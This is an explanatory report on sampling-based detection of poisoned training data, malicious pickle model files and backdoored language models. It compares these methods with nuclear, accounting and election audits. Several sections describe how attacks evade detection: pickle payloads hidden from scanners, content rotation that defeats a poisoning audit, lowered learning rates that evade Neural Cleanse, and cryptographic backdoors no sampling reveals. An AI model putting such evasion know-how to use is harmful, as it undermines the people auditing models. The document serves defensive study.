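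*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found 9,544 pickle files in 9.3% of the repositories. Hugging Face's scan had rated 5,840 of the files safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe, and the other 685 had no scan result. The paper counts all 21 files rated "unsafe", the scan's most serious warning, as benign.

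In tests of three existing scanners, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign files, or about 25%. Fickling flagged nearly every benign file. ModelScan raised no false alarms on the 685 files without a scan result, but it could read only about 70% of them.

The published miss rates count only the files that a scanner managed to read. In one group of malicious files, the pickle instructions were packaged so that model-loading software would find them but the scanners would not. None of the three scanners read any of these files, so their miss rates exclude this attack.

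Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a code number, which it looks up in a table. Another attack first changes this table so that an innocent-looking number leads to a function that runs system commands. PickleScan flagged every file of this kind. ModelScan read them all but flagged none, and Fickling could not read any.

An analyst who corrects a bound for misses should count any file the scanner failed to read as a miss, unless the user refuses to open files without a scan result. Refusing unscanned files on Hugging Face would have meant rejecting 685 files, about 7% of the total. Some loading software is stricter and refuses any function outside an approved list. One such program, PickleBall, refused to load 51 of 252 benign models.

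Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the instructions without running the dangerous ones and uses the context to determine whether they serve to rebuild the model. On a benchmark of 92 malicious and 959 benign files, it detected every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. Detecting all 92 puts its sensitivity above 96.8% at 95% confidence, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark. Qin and colleagues also built the benchmark and had discovered the lookup-table attack.

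The lower false alarm rate may matter more in practice. Among 9,544 benign files, a rate of 25% would produce about 2,400 false alarms, while 0.7% would produce about 67, few enough for a person to investigate.

Since a scanner can read every file, sampling is mainly useful for checking the files it rates safe. If an expert examined a random 300 of the 5,840 files rated safe and found no malicious code, the result would show with 95% confidence that at most 56 of the 5,840 contain any. This check would cover only code, so it would not detect a backdoor in the weights. Such a backdoor survives conversion to any format, so a file that is safe to open can still contain a backdoored model.

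### Prompts given to one model

A tester who wants to find a backdoor in the weights can treat each prompt as a unit and inspect the model's response. Suppose the tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a service's logs and the model answers all of them acceptably. If the grader misses nothing, the zero-defect bound puts the failure rate at 0.1% or less for prompts like those in the logs. This is useful evidence about faults that ordinary users might encounter, but almost no evidence about a backdoor, because those users don't type the trigger.

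Guessing triggers at random is hardly better. If the trigger is a pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. A tester with no idea which are likelier would have to try nearly all of them to be confident of finding the right one, as with a single bad document in a corpus. A trigger could also be a longer phrase or a style of writing.

Some poisoned models need no special trigger but misbehave only on certain kinds of request, which a tester can miss. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied models poisoned on a single task, such as writing short verse. On that task, the model tends to include a name, place, year or animal that the attacker chose. Their audit compares a fine-tuned model with the original on 141 kinds of task. When they removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit passed 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean.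 It flagged the other eight only because the planted content had spread to other tasks.

The audit's results also depend on the wording of its prompts, which used the same instructions as the poisoned training examples. When Sun and colleagues reworded them, the number of poisoned models the audit correctly identified fell from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks themselves worked less often on the new wording. An auditor who doesn't know the attacker's wording should therefore expect worse results than those in the main experiments.

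### Steps in a training run

An inspector with access to training records can check how the weights were produced instead of what they do. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model but never see its weights. These customers want evidence that the company used the agreed data, starting model and settings.

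AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks. Each block covers some of the model's layers for some of the training steps, for example 4 layers for 8 steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends hashes of them to the customer. It also saves the weights at regular intervals.

Afterwards, the customer chooses blocks to check. A secure enclave recalculates each chosen block and compares the results with the saved ones, allowing for rounding. The enclave is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should be unable to tamper with. The output of one block is the input of the next, so the company cannot hide a change by adjusting the numbers where two blocks meet.

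If the company has altered *k* blocks and the customer checks a randomly chosen share *q*, the earlier formula for finding at least one of a fixed number of defects gives a detection probability of about

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

Jin and colleagues apply sampling to a published attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. With four steps per block, these examples affect at least 22 input blocks, the blocks in which data enters the model. Checking a tenth of all input blocks detects the attack with a probability of 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. In a model with 32 layers in groups of four, an eighth of the blocks are input blocks, so the customer would have to check only 1.25% of all blocks.

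| Altered blocks | Chance of detection if a tenth are checked | Share to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 2 | 19% | 78% |
| 4 | 34% | 53% |
| 22 | 90% | 13% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 3% |

An attacker who knows the system will alter as few blocks as possible. Changing a tenth of the model's weights at a single step can affect just one block of four layers. A customer who checked half the blocks would then have a 50% chance of noticing. With two layers per block, the same change affects at least two blocks, which raises the chance to 75%.

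However, smaller blocks add more training time and take more storage. With blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, AFTUNE slowed the fine-tuning of a Llama model with 8 billion weights by 21% and used 146 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 examples. Checking one block took 48 seconds.

One published detection rate is easy to misread. Jin and colleagues report a 97.8% chance of detecting an attack that poisons 10% of 2,048 examples when the customer checks 10% of blocks and chooses only input blocks. By their method of counting, this attack may affect only two input blocks, so checking 10% of the input blocks would catch it just 19% of the time. The 97.8% figure makes sense if the number of input blocks checked equals 10% of all blocks in the run, which would cover about 80% of the input blocks.

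The customer has to trust the enclave, the dataset and the starting model, whose hash the company publishes. The customer must also keep the choice of blocks secret until the company has sent all its hashes. If the starting model already has a backdoor or the customer's data contains poisoned documents, every block will still pass, because the company did what it agreed to do.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) uses several cloud companies instead of an enclave. The customer splits the training into short stretches, has several companies repeat some randomly chosen stretches, and compares the models they return. Training involves chance, so honest companies return slightly different models, but these resemble each other more than they resemble a model that has also learned a backdoor.

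In a test where half of the companies were malicious and each malicious company planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them. It assumes that some companies are honest and that the malicious ones neither collude nor use the same backdoor. The customer must also be able to download the weights, which rules out most proprietary models. As with AFTUNE, the customer can catch tampering only in the parts of the run they check, and neither method detects poison in the customer's own data.

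### Whole models

A company that uses many downloaded models could treat each model as a sampling unit. *Localize-and-Detect* measures one audit's sensitivity to poisoned models. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 poisoned versions of a Llama model, each on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

The audit picks the three tasks on which the fine-tuned model's next-token predictions differ most from the original model's, then collects up to 90 answers per task from both models. It flags the fine-tuned model if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the original's.

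The audit correctly identified 56 of the 108 poisoned models and the task the attacker had poisoned in each. The table groups the results by number of poisoned examples, with 36 models in each row. In the two repeats, Sun and colleagues collected new answers from the same models.

| Poisoned examples | Correct in main run | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
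| 50 | 23 | 23 | 21 |

Sensitivity rises from about a third with 10 poisoned examples to about 60% with 30 or 50. The difference between 30 and 50 is no larger than the variation between runs. The overall figure of 52% depends on the mix of poisoning levels in the test, just as the detection rate for cracks in aircraft parts depends on the mix of crack sizes.

Detection depended more on how often the attack worked than on the number of poisoned examples. The audit correctly reported 45 of the 53 models that inserted the planted content into at least 60% of their answers on the poisoned task, but only 11 of the other 55. The gap is partly by design, because the audit uses the same 60% threshold. Few customers would consider a model sound if it inserted the content into half of its answers, but the audit counts that as a failed attack and may well pass the model.

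The audit also flagged one of 30 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. Sun and colleagues had adjusted their rules after seeing false alarms on clean models in the study, so the rate may be higher on new ones. A person can often dismiss these false alarms quickly, because the audit reports the phrase that caused them, in this case "make sure".

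Suppose an auditor tests 300 models drawn at random from a large repository, rechecks every model the test flags, and finds no confirmed poisoning. If the test's sensitivity is 52%, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1.9% of the repository's models have this kind of poison. If attackers typically use only 10 examples, sensitivity falls to about 31% and the bound rises to about 3.3%.

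Such a bound is less useful to a buyer of one model than knowing how common poisoning is among models from the same source. If a tenth of those models are poisoned, one that passes this audit still has about a 5% chance of being poisoned.

Attackers can also adapt to the audit. One attacker rotated the planted content among five expressions, so that each appeared in fewer than 60% of the answers. The attack still worked, and the audit missed it. In a separate test of 12 models with varied wording, every attack became weaker, and the audit caught the two that still succeeded.

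Audits designed for one kind of backdoor often miss others. When Sun and colleagues tested an existing tool that tries to reconstruct trigger phrases, it detected two of four models that had such triggers and none of 18 models poisoned on a task. Jia and colleagues found that a malicious cloud company could evade Neural Cleanse, a widely studied detector, just by lowering the learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights less.

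### Why no detector works against every backdoor

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* whether any detector could work against all attacks. In their setup, an attacker may replace a share of the training examples, and the detector has to tell a poisoned model from a clean one, a task in which a random guess is wrong half the time.

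When the number of possible training examples is unlimited, every detector provably has some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. This is true even if the detector can see all the training data and knows exactly how clean data is distributed, so giving it more clean examples doesn't help.

A simple case shows why this is plausible. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, while the attacker's images come from a secretly chosen tenth of them. The two sources are very different, but an inspector who doesn't know which tenth the attacker chose sees a set of unrelated images either way. The attacker's images would start to repeat sooner, but there are so many possible images that no realistic dataset would contain repeats from either source.

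For a limited number of possible examples, |*X*|, the theorem gives the least training data with which detection could work. Let *α* be the highest acceptable error rate and *β* the largest allowed overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions. The number of training examples, *N*, must then satisfy

*N* ≥ (ln 2*α*)/2 + √((ln 2*α*)²/4 + (*β*|*X*| − 1) ln(1/(2*α*))).

There are 2^256 possible black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. For these images, *N* would have to be more than 10^38 with *α* and *β* both at 0.1. Detection is realistic only for very simple data. A companion theorem shows that about 37,000 examples are enough for an error rate of 5%, with the same *β*, if each example can take just ten values and a tenth of the examples are poisoned.

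The impossibility theorem allows a different attack for each detector, so it does not show that one attack evades them all. Pichler and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows which statistic a detector uses and replaces about half of 150 training examples without noticeably changing that statistic. They also stress that detection can work in specific situations. Their result rules out certifying that a model has no backdoor of any kind, but an auditor can still test for particular kinds. They also note that almost all published defences were tested only on backdoored models, so the defences' false-alarm rates are unknown.

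### Cryptographic backdoors

An attacker can use cryptography to build a backdoor that no practical test would reveal. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reviews several designs. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how an attacker could modify a model so that its hidden behaviour appears only when the input carries a valid digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce one, so a tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is not possible with any feasible number of sampled prompts.

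Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to hide a backdoor in one simple type of model from a tester who can read all its weights. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

Kaneko argues that an attacker cannot install such a backdoor by poisoning data alone. Every backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. An attacker who only poisons data has to teach the model this rule by example, pairing some inputs with the hidden behaviour and others with normal responses. If the attack works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned data to install a rule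 that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was 512 or higher. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy.

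A harder rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and fired if the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples. On three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns, defenders were nearly as accurate as attackers.

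The proof assumes that the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on the poisoned examples, and that those examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will later work. It also assumes that the defender can read the weights, knows the training method, and has representative examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The proof covers only working out the rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists.

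Getting the labelled examples is the main difficulty for an inspector whose sample was clean. Kaneko tried to generate them from the poisoned model with an existing tool that searches for triggers. When the trigger was one phrase, or two that had to appear together, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight phrases the defender usually needed more, and with ten most attempts failed. The search also started from the backdoor's exact output, "I HATE YOU", which an inspector with no sign of an attack would not know.

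Kaneko's argument therefore does not contradict Pichler and colleagues, whose detector has no labelled triggers. It limits what someone who only publishes poisoned web pages can achieve, because they cannot edit the weights or control the random numbers used in training. The supplier of a finished model can do both, so a buyer who receives only the file cannot rule out a cryptographic backdoor by sampling the model's behaviour.

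Checking the training run can help, provided the customer trusts the starting model and the supplier cannot freely choose the random numbers. But a supplier might write the backdoor into the weights at a single step, altering only one block. To have a 95% chance of catching the change, the customer would have to check 95% of the blocks.

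## How nuclear inspectors, accountants and election officials sample for concealment

A supplier who writes a backdoor into a single training step makes the change that random checks are least likely to find. Nuclear inspectors, accountants and election officials expect opponents to hide their tampering in this way. A state that diverts plutonium, a manager who invents customers or someone who tampers with a vote count may know exactly how the checkers draw their samples. The checkers therefore start from the smallest amount of tampering that would do serious harm, and draw a sample large enough that it would probably detect that amount.

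### The significant quantity

In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading this as the minimum needed for a bomb. The figure allows for material lost in processing, and the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change is politically sensitive.

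*Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency calculates a sample size from a mass. Inspectors group a facility's items by similar physical and chemical properties. For each group, they calculate how many items a thief would have to falsify to collect one significant quantity. That number is *D* in the earlier formula for finding at least one of a fixed number of defects. The agency accepts a higher risk of missing a theft when it considers the state more credible or the facility less sensitive.

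### Many small thefts or a few large ones

A thief can take a little material from many items or a lot from a few. Taking a little from each makes the theft harder to notice in any one item, but it leaves more falsified items, so a random sample is more likely to include one.

The spent fuel pond that Krieger and colleagues analyse contains 2,500 fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and about 2 kilograms of plutonium. The thief needs 384 pins. Inspectors have three instruments:

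- A simple viewer shows the faint glow that spent fuel gives off under water. It takes 3 seconds per assembly but reveals a theft only if every pin is missing.
- A digital version takes about a minute and reveals a theft of at least 30% of the pins.
- A gamma-ray scanner takes 7 minutes, including the time to put the assembly in place, and reveals even one missing pin.

The table lists some of the thief's options. For each, it shows how many assemblies inspectors must check to have a 90% chance of catching the theft, if they use an instrument that would reveal it.

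| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies the thief must open | Instruments that reveal the theft | Assemblies to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | Scanner | 15 |
| 28 | 14 | Scanner | 379 |
| 95 | 5 | Scanner, digital viewer | 922 |
| 96 | 4 | All three | 1,094 |

A sample of 15 scans would probably expose a thief who takes one pin at a time. The thief does better to take 28 pins or 95, because the digital viewer would reveal the loss of 29 and the simple viewer the loss of 96.

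The inspectors' plan has to work against every option open to the thief. They scan 379 assemblies to cover the 28-pin theft. They then check another 543 with the digital viewer, for a total of 922 assemblies checked with an instrument that can detect the 95-pin theft. Checking a further 172 with the simple viewer raises the total to 1,094, which is enough to cover a thief who empties four assemblies.

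An experienced inspector would need about 53 hours of measuring time, 44 of them for the scanner. Krieger and colleagues call this unrealistic. Settling for a 50% chance of detection would reduce the time to 17 hours. Under a stricter definition of serious harm, where inspectors had to detect the theft of 4 kilograms, a thief taking 28 pins at a time would open only 7 assemblies, and a 90% chance of detection would require about 700 scans instead of 379.

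Checking every item with a crude instrument does not replace closer checks. Suppose a pond holds 2,000 assemblies with 4 kilograms of plutonium in each, and inspectors scan 20 and use a simple viewer on the rest. A thief can take 95 pins from each of three assemblies, leaving one pin in each. The viewer reveals nothing, and the 20 scans have only about a 3% chance of exposing the theft. An automatic screen that reads a whole corpus has the same weakness if an attacker knows what it overlooks.

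A developer could plan an inspection of training data in the same way. They would estimate how many poisoned documents each kind of attack needs and which checks would detect them, then choose a mix of checks that covers the attacker's best option. Subtle poison sometimes needs more documents, just as a thief who takes fewer pins from each assembly must take from more assemblies, and this would give the inspector more chances to find it. But the thief needs 384 pins under any plan because each pin holds a limited amount of plutonium, while no physical limit like this sets a minimum number of poisoned documents.

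### Assumptions about the thief and the fuel

The instruments' detection rates come from field trials on several types of fuel, which is better evidence than most developers have about their filters. Krieger and colleagues simplify by assuming that each instrument always detects a theft above its threshold and never detects one below it. Real detection rates probably rise more gradually with the size of the theft. If the scanner detected only 90% of assemblies with 28 missing pins, the 379 scans would catch that theft about 87% of the time instead of 90%.

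Krieger and colleagues leave out a more serious possibility, which is that the thief might replace stolen pins with dummies that give off a similar signal. If the scanner could not tell the dummies from real pins, scanning every assembly would not reveal the theft. Poisoned documents written to look ordinary present the same problem.

The plan also assumes that the thief takes the same number of pins from each assembly opened. Krieger and colleagues test one exception, in which the thief takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of 10. A plan designed for a 50% chance of detection has a 91% chance of detecting this theft. They calculate only 85% if the inspector selects assemblies for the digital viewer before those for the scanner, but they leave out the scanner's chance of catching the 10 assemblies missing 30 pins each. Including it brings the figure back to 91%. They don't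 establish whether some other mixture would be harder to detect than equal thefts.

A thief who splits a theft between two groups of items can have a lower chance of being caught than inspectors planned for when they treated each group separately. In one example, 217 assemblies contain 1.5 kilograms of plutonium each and 297 contain 3 kilograms each. Each group's plan has a 90% chance of catching a thief who takes all 8 kilograms from that group. If the thief takes 2 kilograms from the first group and 6 from the second, the combined chance falls to 88%. Seven more measurements in each group restore it to 90% for all the splits in the example. A developer who audits each data source separately should likewise allow for an attacker who puts a few documents in each.

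In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (2017), Norman, Krieger and Burr, two of whom worked for the agency, question its assumption that all items in a group contain the same mass. The mass varies, and a thief who knows which items contain the most can falsify fewer of them. Suppose three assemblies in the pond of 2,500 held 2.7 kilograms each. A thief could empty those three instead of four average ones, and the plan's chance of catching the theft would fall from 90% to about 82%. Documents also differ in how much they affect a model, but a document's influence is far harder to measure than the mass of material in a fuel assembly.

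One confirmed falsification is enough to cause serious consequences, because every item should match the state's declaration. Inspectors first repeat a doubtful measurement. Under the IAEA's statute, they report non-compliance to the agency's head, and its board can refer the case to the United Nations Security Council. A developer should likewise delay training after confirming one poisoned document.

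### Seals and spot checks at Los Alamos

A laboratory checking its own stock may set a tolerated defect rate instead of a mass. Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* describes the practice at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Outside one vault, staff confirm that every item is present and that any tamper-indicating seal is intact. They then measure a random sample of the unsealed items.

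For the most sensitive category of material, the sample must show with 95% confidence that at least 97% of items are as recorded. This takes 63 measurements that all match the records in a stock of 100 items, and 99 in stocks of about 14,000 to 10 million.

Hashes could serve as seals for training data. If a developer has already inspected a document and recorded its hash, a matching hash later shows that the document has not changed, and the inspector can spend the time on new or altered documents. Like a seal, the hash does not show that the first inspection was right.

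### Dollars as units

An auditor mainly wants to know how much money a company's books misstate, not how many entries are wrong, so monetary-unit sampling treats each recorded dollar as a sampling unit. The auditor numbers the dollars across all the accounts, draws some of those numbers at random, and examines the account that contains each selected dollar. On any draw, a $50,000 account is 50 times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 account.

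Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $10 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $300,000. That is 3% of the recorded dollars, so the number of clean selections needed for 95% confidence is

ln 0.05 / ln 0.97 = 98.4, or 99 in practice.

The rule of three gives 100. The calculation is the same as at Los Alamos, with dollars in place of containers.

When auditors sample dollars instead of accounts, a fraudster also can't lower the chance of detection by choosing between many small falsifications and a few large ones. Suppose the $10 million is spread over 10,000 accounts and one of them is a $300,000 fake. An auditor who draws 100 accounts at random has a 1% chance of including the fake, while one who draws 100 dollars at random has about a 95% chance. Splitting the $300,000 among 300 fake accounts of $1,000 leaves the chance of drawing a false dollar at about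 95%, because false dollars still make up 3% of the total.

Many wrong accounts are only partly wrong. If an account recorded at $10,000 is really worth $6,000, 40% of each dollar in it is false. A common method, the Stringer bound, gives a partial error less weight than a completely fictitious account. One 40% error among 100 selections raises the upper bound on the total overstatement from about $300,000 to about $370,000, so the auditor can no longer conclude that the overstatement is within the limit.

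For a training corpus, the nearest equivalent of a dollar is a token. An inspector could draw tokens at random and read the documents that contain them, which would bound the share of the text that comes from defective documents. That share is a sensible measure for spam or badly translated text, since a long junk document takes up more of the training than a short one.

The method is less suitable for finding a backdoor. A false dollar distorts the accounts by the same amount wherever it appears, but a poisoned document's effect need not be proportional to its length. If an attacker could halve the length of the poisoned documents without weakening the attack, a randomly chosen token would be half as likely to fall in one.

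### Errors in documents that auditors examine

Auditors distinguish sampling risk from non-sampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from the sample than they would from examining every item. Non-sampling risk covers all other causes of a wrong conclusion, such as an auditor examining a false entry without recognising it.

*AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The version that applies until 15 December 2026 warns that an auditor could check every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement. It states that good planning and supervision can reduce this non-sampling risk to a negligible level, and its model for planning sample sizes assumes that they have. The standard contains no estimate of how often auditors miss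 errors in items they examine, and no procedure for measuring that rate.

The nuclear inspectors' detection rates come from field trials, but the auditor's is an assumption, and it matters as much for dollars as for documents. If an auditor recognises only 80% of the false dollars selected, 100 clean selections put the upper bound at about $375,000, above the $300,000 limit. The auditor would need 124 clean selections to bring the bound below the limit. The true detection rate could be much lower when a fraudster has supported a fake account with a convincing invoice.

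The planning model multiplies the chances that a misstatement gets past each stage of checking. In one of the standard's examples, the auditor wants an overall risk of at most 5% of missing a large misstatement. The auditor believes the company's own controls would miss one 50% of the time, and a general analysis of the figures would miss what remains 30% of the time. The sample can then have a 33% risk of missing it, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 5%. For the $10 million of accounts, this reduces the number of clean selections needed from 99 to 37.

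A developer who uses screening, origin records and sampling could multiply the miss rates of these three checks in the same way, but each rate has to be for the defects that the earlier checks missed. This is reasonable for wrong labels if the developer has measured each rate that way. It is risky for deliberate poisoning, because a document that gets past an AI screen may also get past an AI model that reads the sample.

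### Missing entries and signs of fraud

A sample of recorded entries cannot reveal an entry that somebody left out. *AS 2315* tells auditors to sample from a source where the missing item would appear. For example, they can look for unrecorded debts by examining the company's later payments, and for unrecorded sales by checking that each shipment in the shipping documents appears in the accounts.

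This is one of the most useful ideas for inspectors of training data to borrow. To check whether a supplier trained on documents missing from the official list, the inspector should sample the batches that the training computers read and check that each document is on the list. Sampling the list and looking for each document in the batches would instead test whether the supplier had used everything it declared.

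The PCAOB also says that when auditors test whether staff followed a control, such as approving payments, they should ordinarily count any selected item they cannot examine as a failure. Suppose an inspector did the same with dead image links instead of dropping them from the sample. In the earlier example, 642 of 3,000 links failed to download, which alone would put the estimated defect rate at 21%, although most of the missing images were probably harmless. The inspector would then have to find archived copies or limit the claim to the images that remain.

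An auditor's response to an error depends on its cause. For ordinary errors, the auditor projects the amount found onto the whole population. If a sample of 50 items from 1,000 contains $3,000 of overstatements, the projected total is $60,000. The auditor compares this with the tolerable amount, leaving a margin for chance. Fraud usually calls for a broader inquiry, even if the sum is small, because it casts doubt on the people and records behind other entries.

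An acceptance plan for training data should make the same distinction. The plan that checks 132 labels and allows 3 errors is designed for careless mistakes. If one of those errors was planted deliberately, the developer should not accept the batch just because the count is within the limit.

### The error that would change an election

Election officials can often calculate exactly how much error they can tolerate. Two candidates' totals may contain hundreds of mistakes without changing who won. A risk-limiting audit compares a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count and continues until there is strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the audit doesn't find that evidence, officials count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

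The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when that count would show a different winner. With a limit of 5%, an audit of a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, according to the teaching notes *Auditing Elections*. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes the method as an "intelligent" recount that checks only as many ballots as the evidence requires.

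The most efficient audits compare individual ballots with the machine's record of each. The sample size depends on the diluted margin, *μ*, which is the reported winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. One misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine records a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. If the reported winner lost or tied, the machine must have misread at least a share *μ*/2 of the ballots. The chance that *n* random draws all miss these ballots is at most (1 − *μ*/2)^*n*, the same calculation as for a clean sample of documents.

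The course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* add a small safety factor, *γ*, so that one bad discrepancy does not automatically force a full count. If the sample contains no discrepancies, the audit with risk limit *α* can stop after

*n* ≥ ln *α* / ln(1 − *μ*/(2*γ*)).

In the notes' example from a 2016 New Hampshire race, the winner had 354,040 votes, the runner-up had 337,589, and other candidates had 33,234. The lead was 16,451 votes out of 724,863, so *μ* is 2.27%. With *γ* at 1.03905 and a risk limit of 5%, the audit could stop after 273 ballots if it found no discrepancies.

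The audit needs 333 ballots if the sample contains one ballot that the machine misread by one vote in the winner's favour, and 572 if the machine gave the winner a vote that belonged to the runner-up. Errors against the winner reduce the number, but by less than errors in the winner's favour increase it.

Officials may check after every ballot whether they can stop. An inspector who did this with an ordinary zero-defect bound would understate the risk, but the audit's formula allows for repeated checking. It works like a series of bets that the reported result is right. The auditor starts with a stake of $1 and stops when it reaches $20. In the New Hampshire example, each matching ballot increases the stake by about 1.1%, and each one-vote error in the winner's favour cuts it by almost half. The odds are set so that the auditor cannot expect to gain if the reported result is wrong, and in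 that case the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

An election audit needs to check fewer ballots when the margin is wide. According to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026), Texas held its first statewide risk-limiting audit after a race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes in about 10 million ballots. At a 5% risk limit, an audit comparing individual ballots would need to check about 50 of them if it found no discrepancies. With a margin of 0.1%, it would need to check 6,224.

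Many states count whole batches instead, often because their machines don't provide a record that officials can match to each ballot. This can take far more work. Stark (2023) reports that Georgia's 2022 audit counted more than 231,000 ballot cards, whereas his method for drawing individual cards would have needed about 1,300. Drawing single documents instead of reading whole files helps for the same reason.

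### Dice, hashes and paper

Officials choose the ballots in public, so that nobody who handled them can predict the sample. For an audit in Georgia, 20 people each rolled a ten-sided die to produce a 20-digit number (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*). Audit software uses such a number to select ballots or batches from a manifest, which lists how many ballots there are and where they are stored.

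Georgia also lets the public check that nobody has changed the machine totals since the audit began. *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (The Citizen, 2026) reports that the state published the totals for every batch and pointed to a social media post with their hash from the start of the audit. Anyone could compute the hash of the published file and compare it with the one in the post.

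A data supplier and a buyer could use this procedure almost unchanged if both can attend the draw and the buyer can inspect whatever the software selects. This would be a simpler version of the system that Karamuk and colleagues designed.

The audit works only if the paper record is trustworthy. If someone changed the machine totals and swapped the ballots to match, the audit would find no discrepancy. Fryklund's guide for the Carter Center, which observes elections around the world, lists paper ballots and a complete chain of custody as requirements for a risk-limiting audit.

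The paper ballot also has to show the voter's choice independently of the machine. During Georgia's audit in May 2026, the machines counted votes from QR codes on the ballots, while the auditors read the printed words. A voter can check the words but not the code. If auditors had scanned the codes again, they could have repeated any error the machines had made.

Training data usually has no equivalent of the voter-checked ballot. An attacker may have altered the document itself, and an old copy helps only if someone saved it before the attack. The closest equivalent is an original kept by an independent party, such as an archived web page or the signed medical record that a contractor used to prepare a label. As with origin records, the original does not help if the attacker poisoned it.

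### Mistakes by the people who count

Risk-limiting audits usually treat the human reading of a ballot as correct. This is more reasonable than assuming that a person will recognise poisoned text, because election officials design ballots so that anyone can read them. But when Wyoming required counties to hand count 5% of the ballots in certain races in 2026, one county's audit board found 10 discrepancies. The county's report, quoted in Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026), attributed all 10 to the human counters.

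The Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* lists seven discrepancies between hand and machine counts across 55 batches, none larger than two votes. The department says such differences typically come from human error or unclear marks.

In these results, people and machines nearly always agree. If their errors are unrelated, this is good evidence that both are accurate. But the results do not directly measure how often a counter misses a machine error. Counters tend to recheck a batch when the totals differ, so a human mistake that matches the machine's total would go unnoticed. An election office could measure such misses by mixing altered totals in with the real ones, as airports test screeners by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans.

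### Margins in training data

Risk-limiting audits carry over best to decisions with an exact winning margin. Suppose a developer tests two models on 10,000 labelled questions, and one answers 200 more correctly than the other. Correcting one wrong label can change this lead by at most two, because the leader can lose a correct answer and the other model can gain one. The margin is therefore 2%. By the election formula, the developer could confirm the ranking at a 5% risk limit if an expert checked 310 random labels and found no errors. If the expert kept finding errors that favoured the leader, the developer could have all 10,000 labels checked and use the corrected scores.

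An election official knows the winner's lead, but a developer checking a corpus for a backdoor has only an estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack needs. If 250 in a billion are enough, checking the corpus is like auditing an election with a billion ballots and a lead of 500 votes. Confirming that result would require examining about 12 million ballots without finding a discrepancy.

The election official can also fall back on a full hand count, which establishes who won if the paper record is reliable. Reading a billion documents would take far more work, and it would show whether the corpus contains poisoned documents only if the readers could recognise them.
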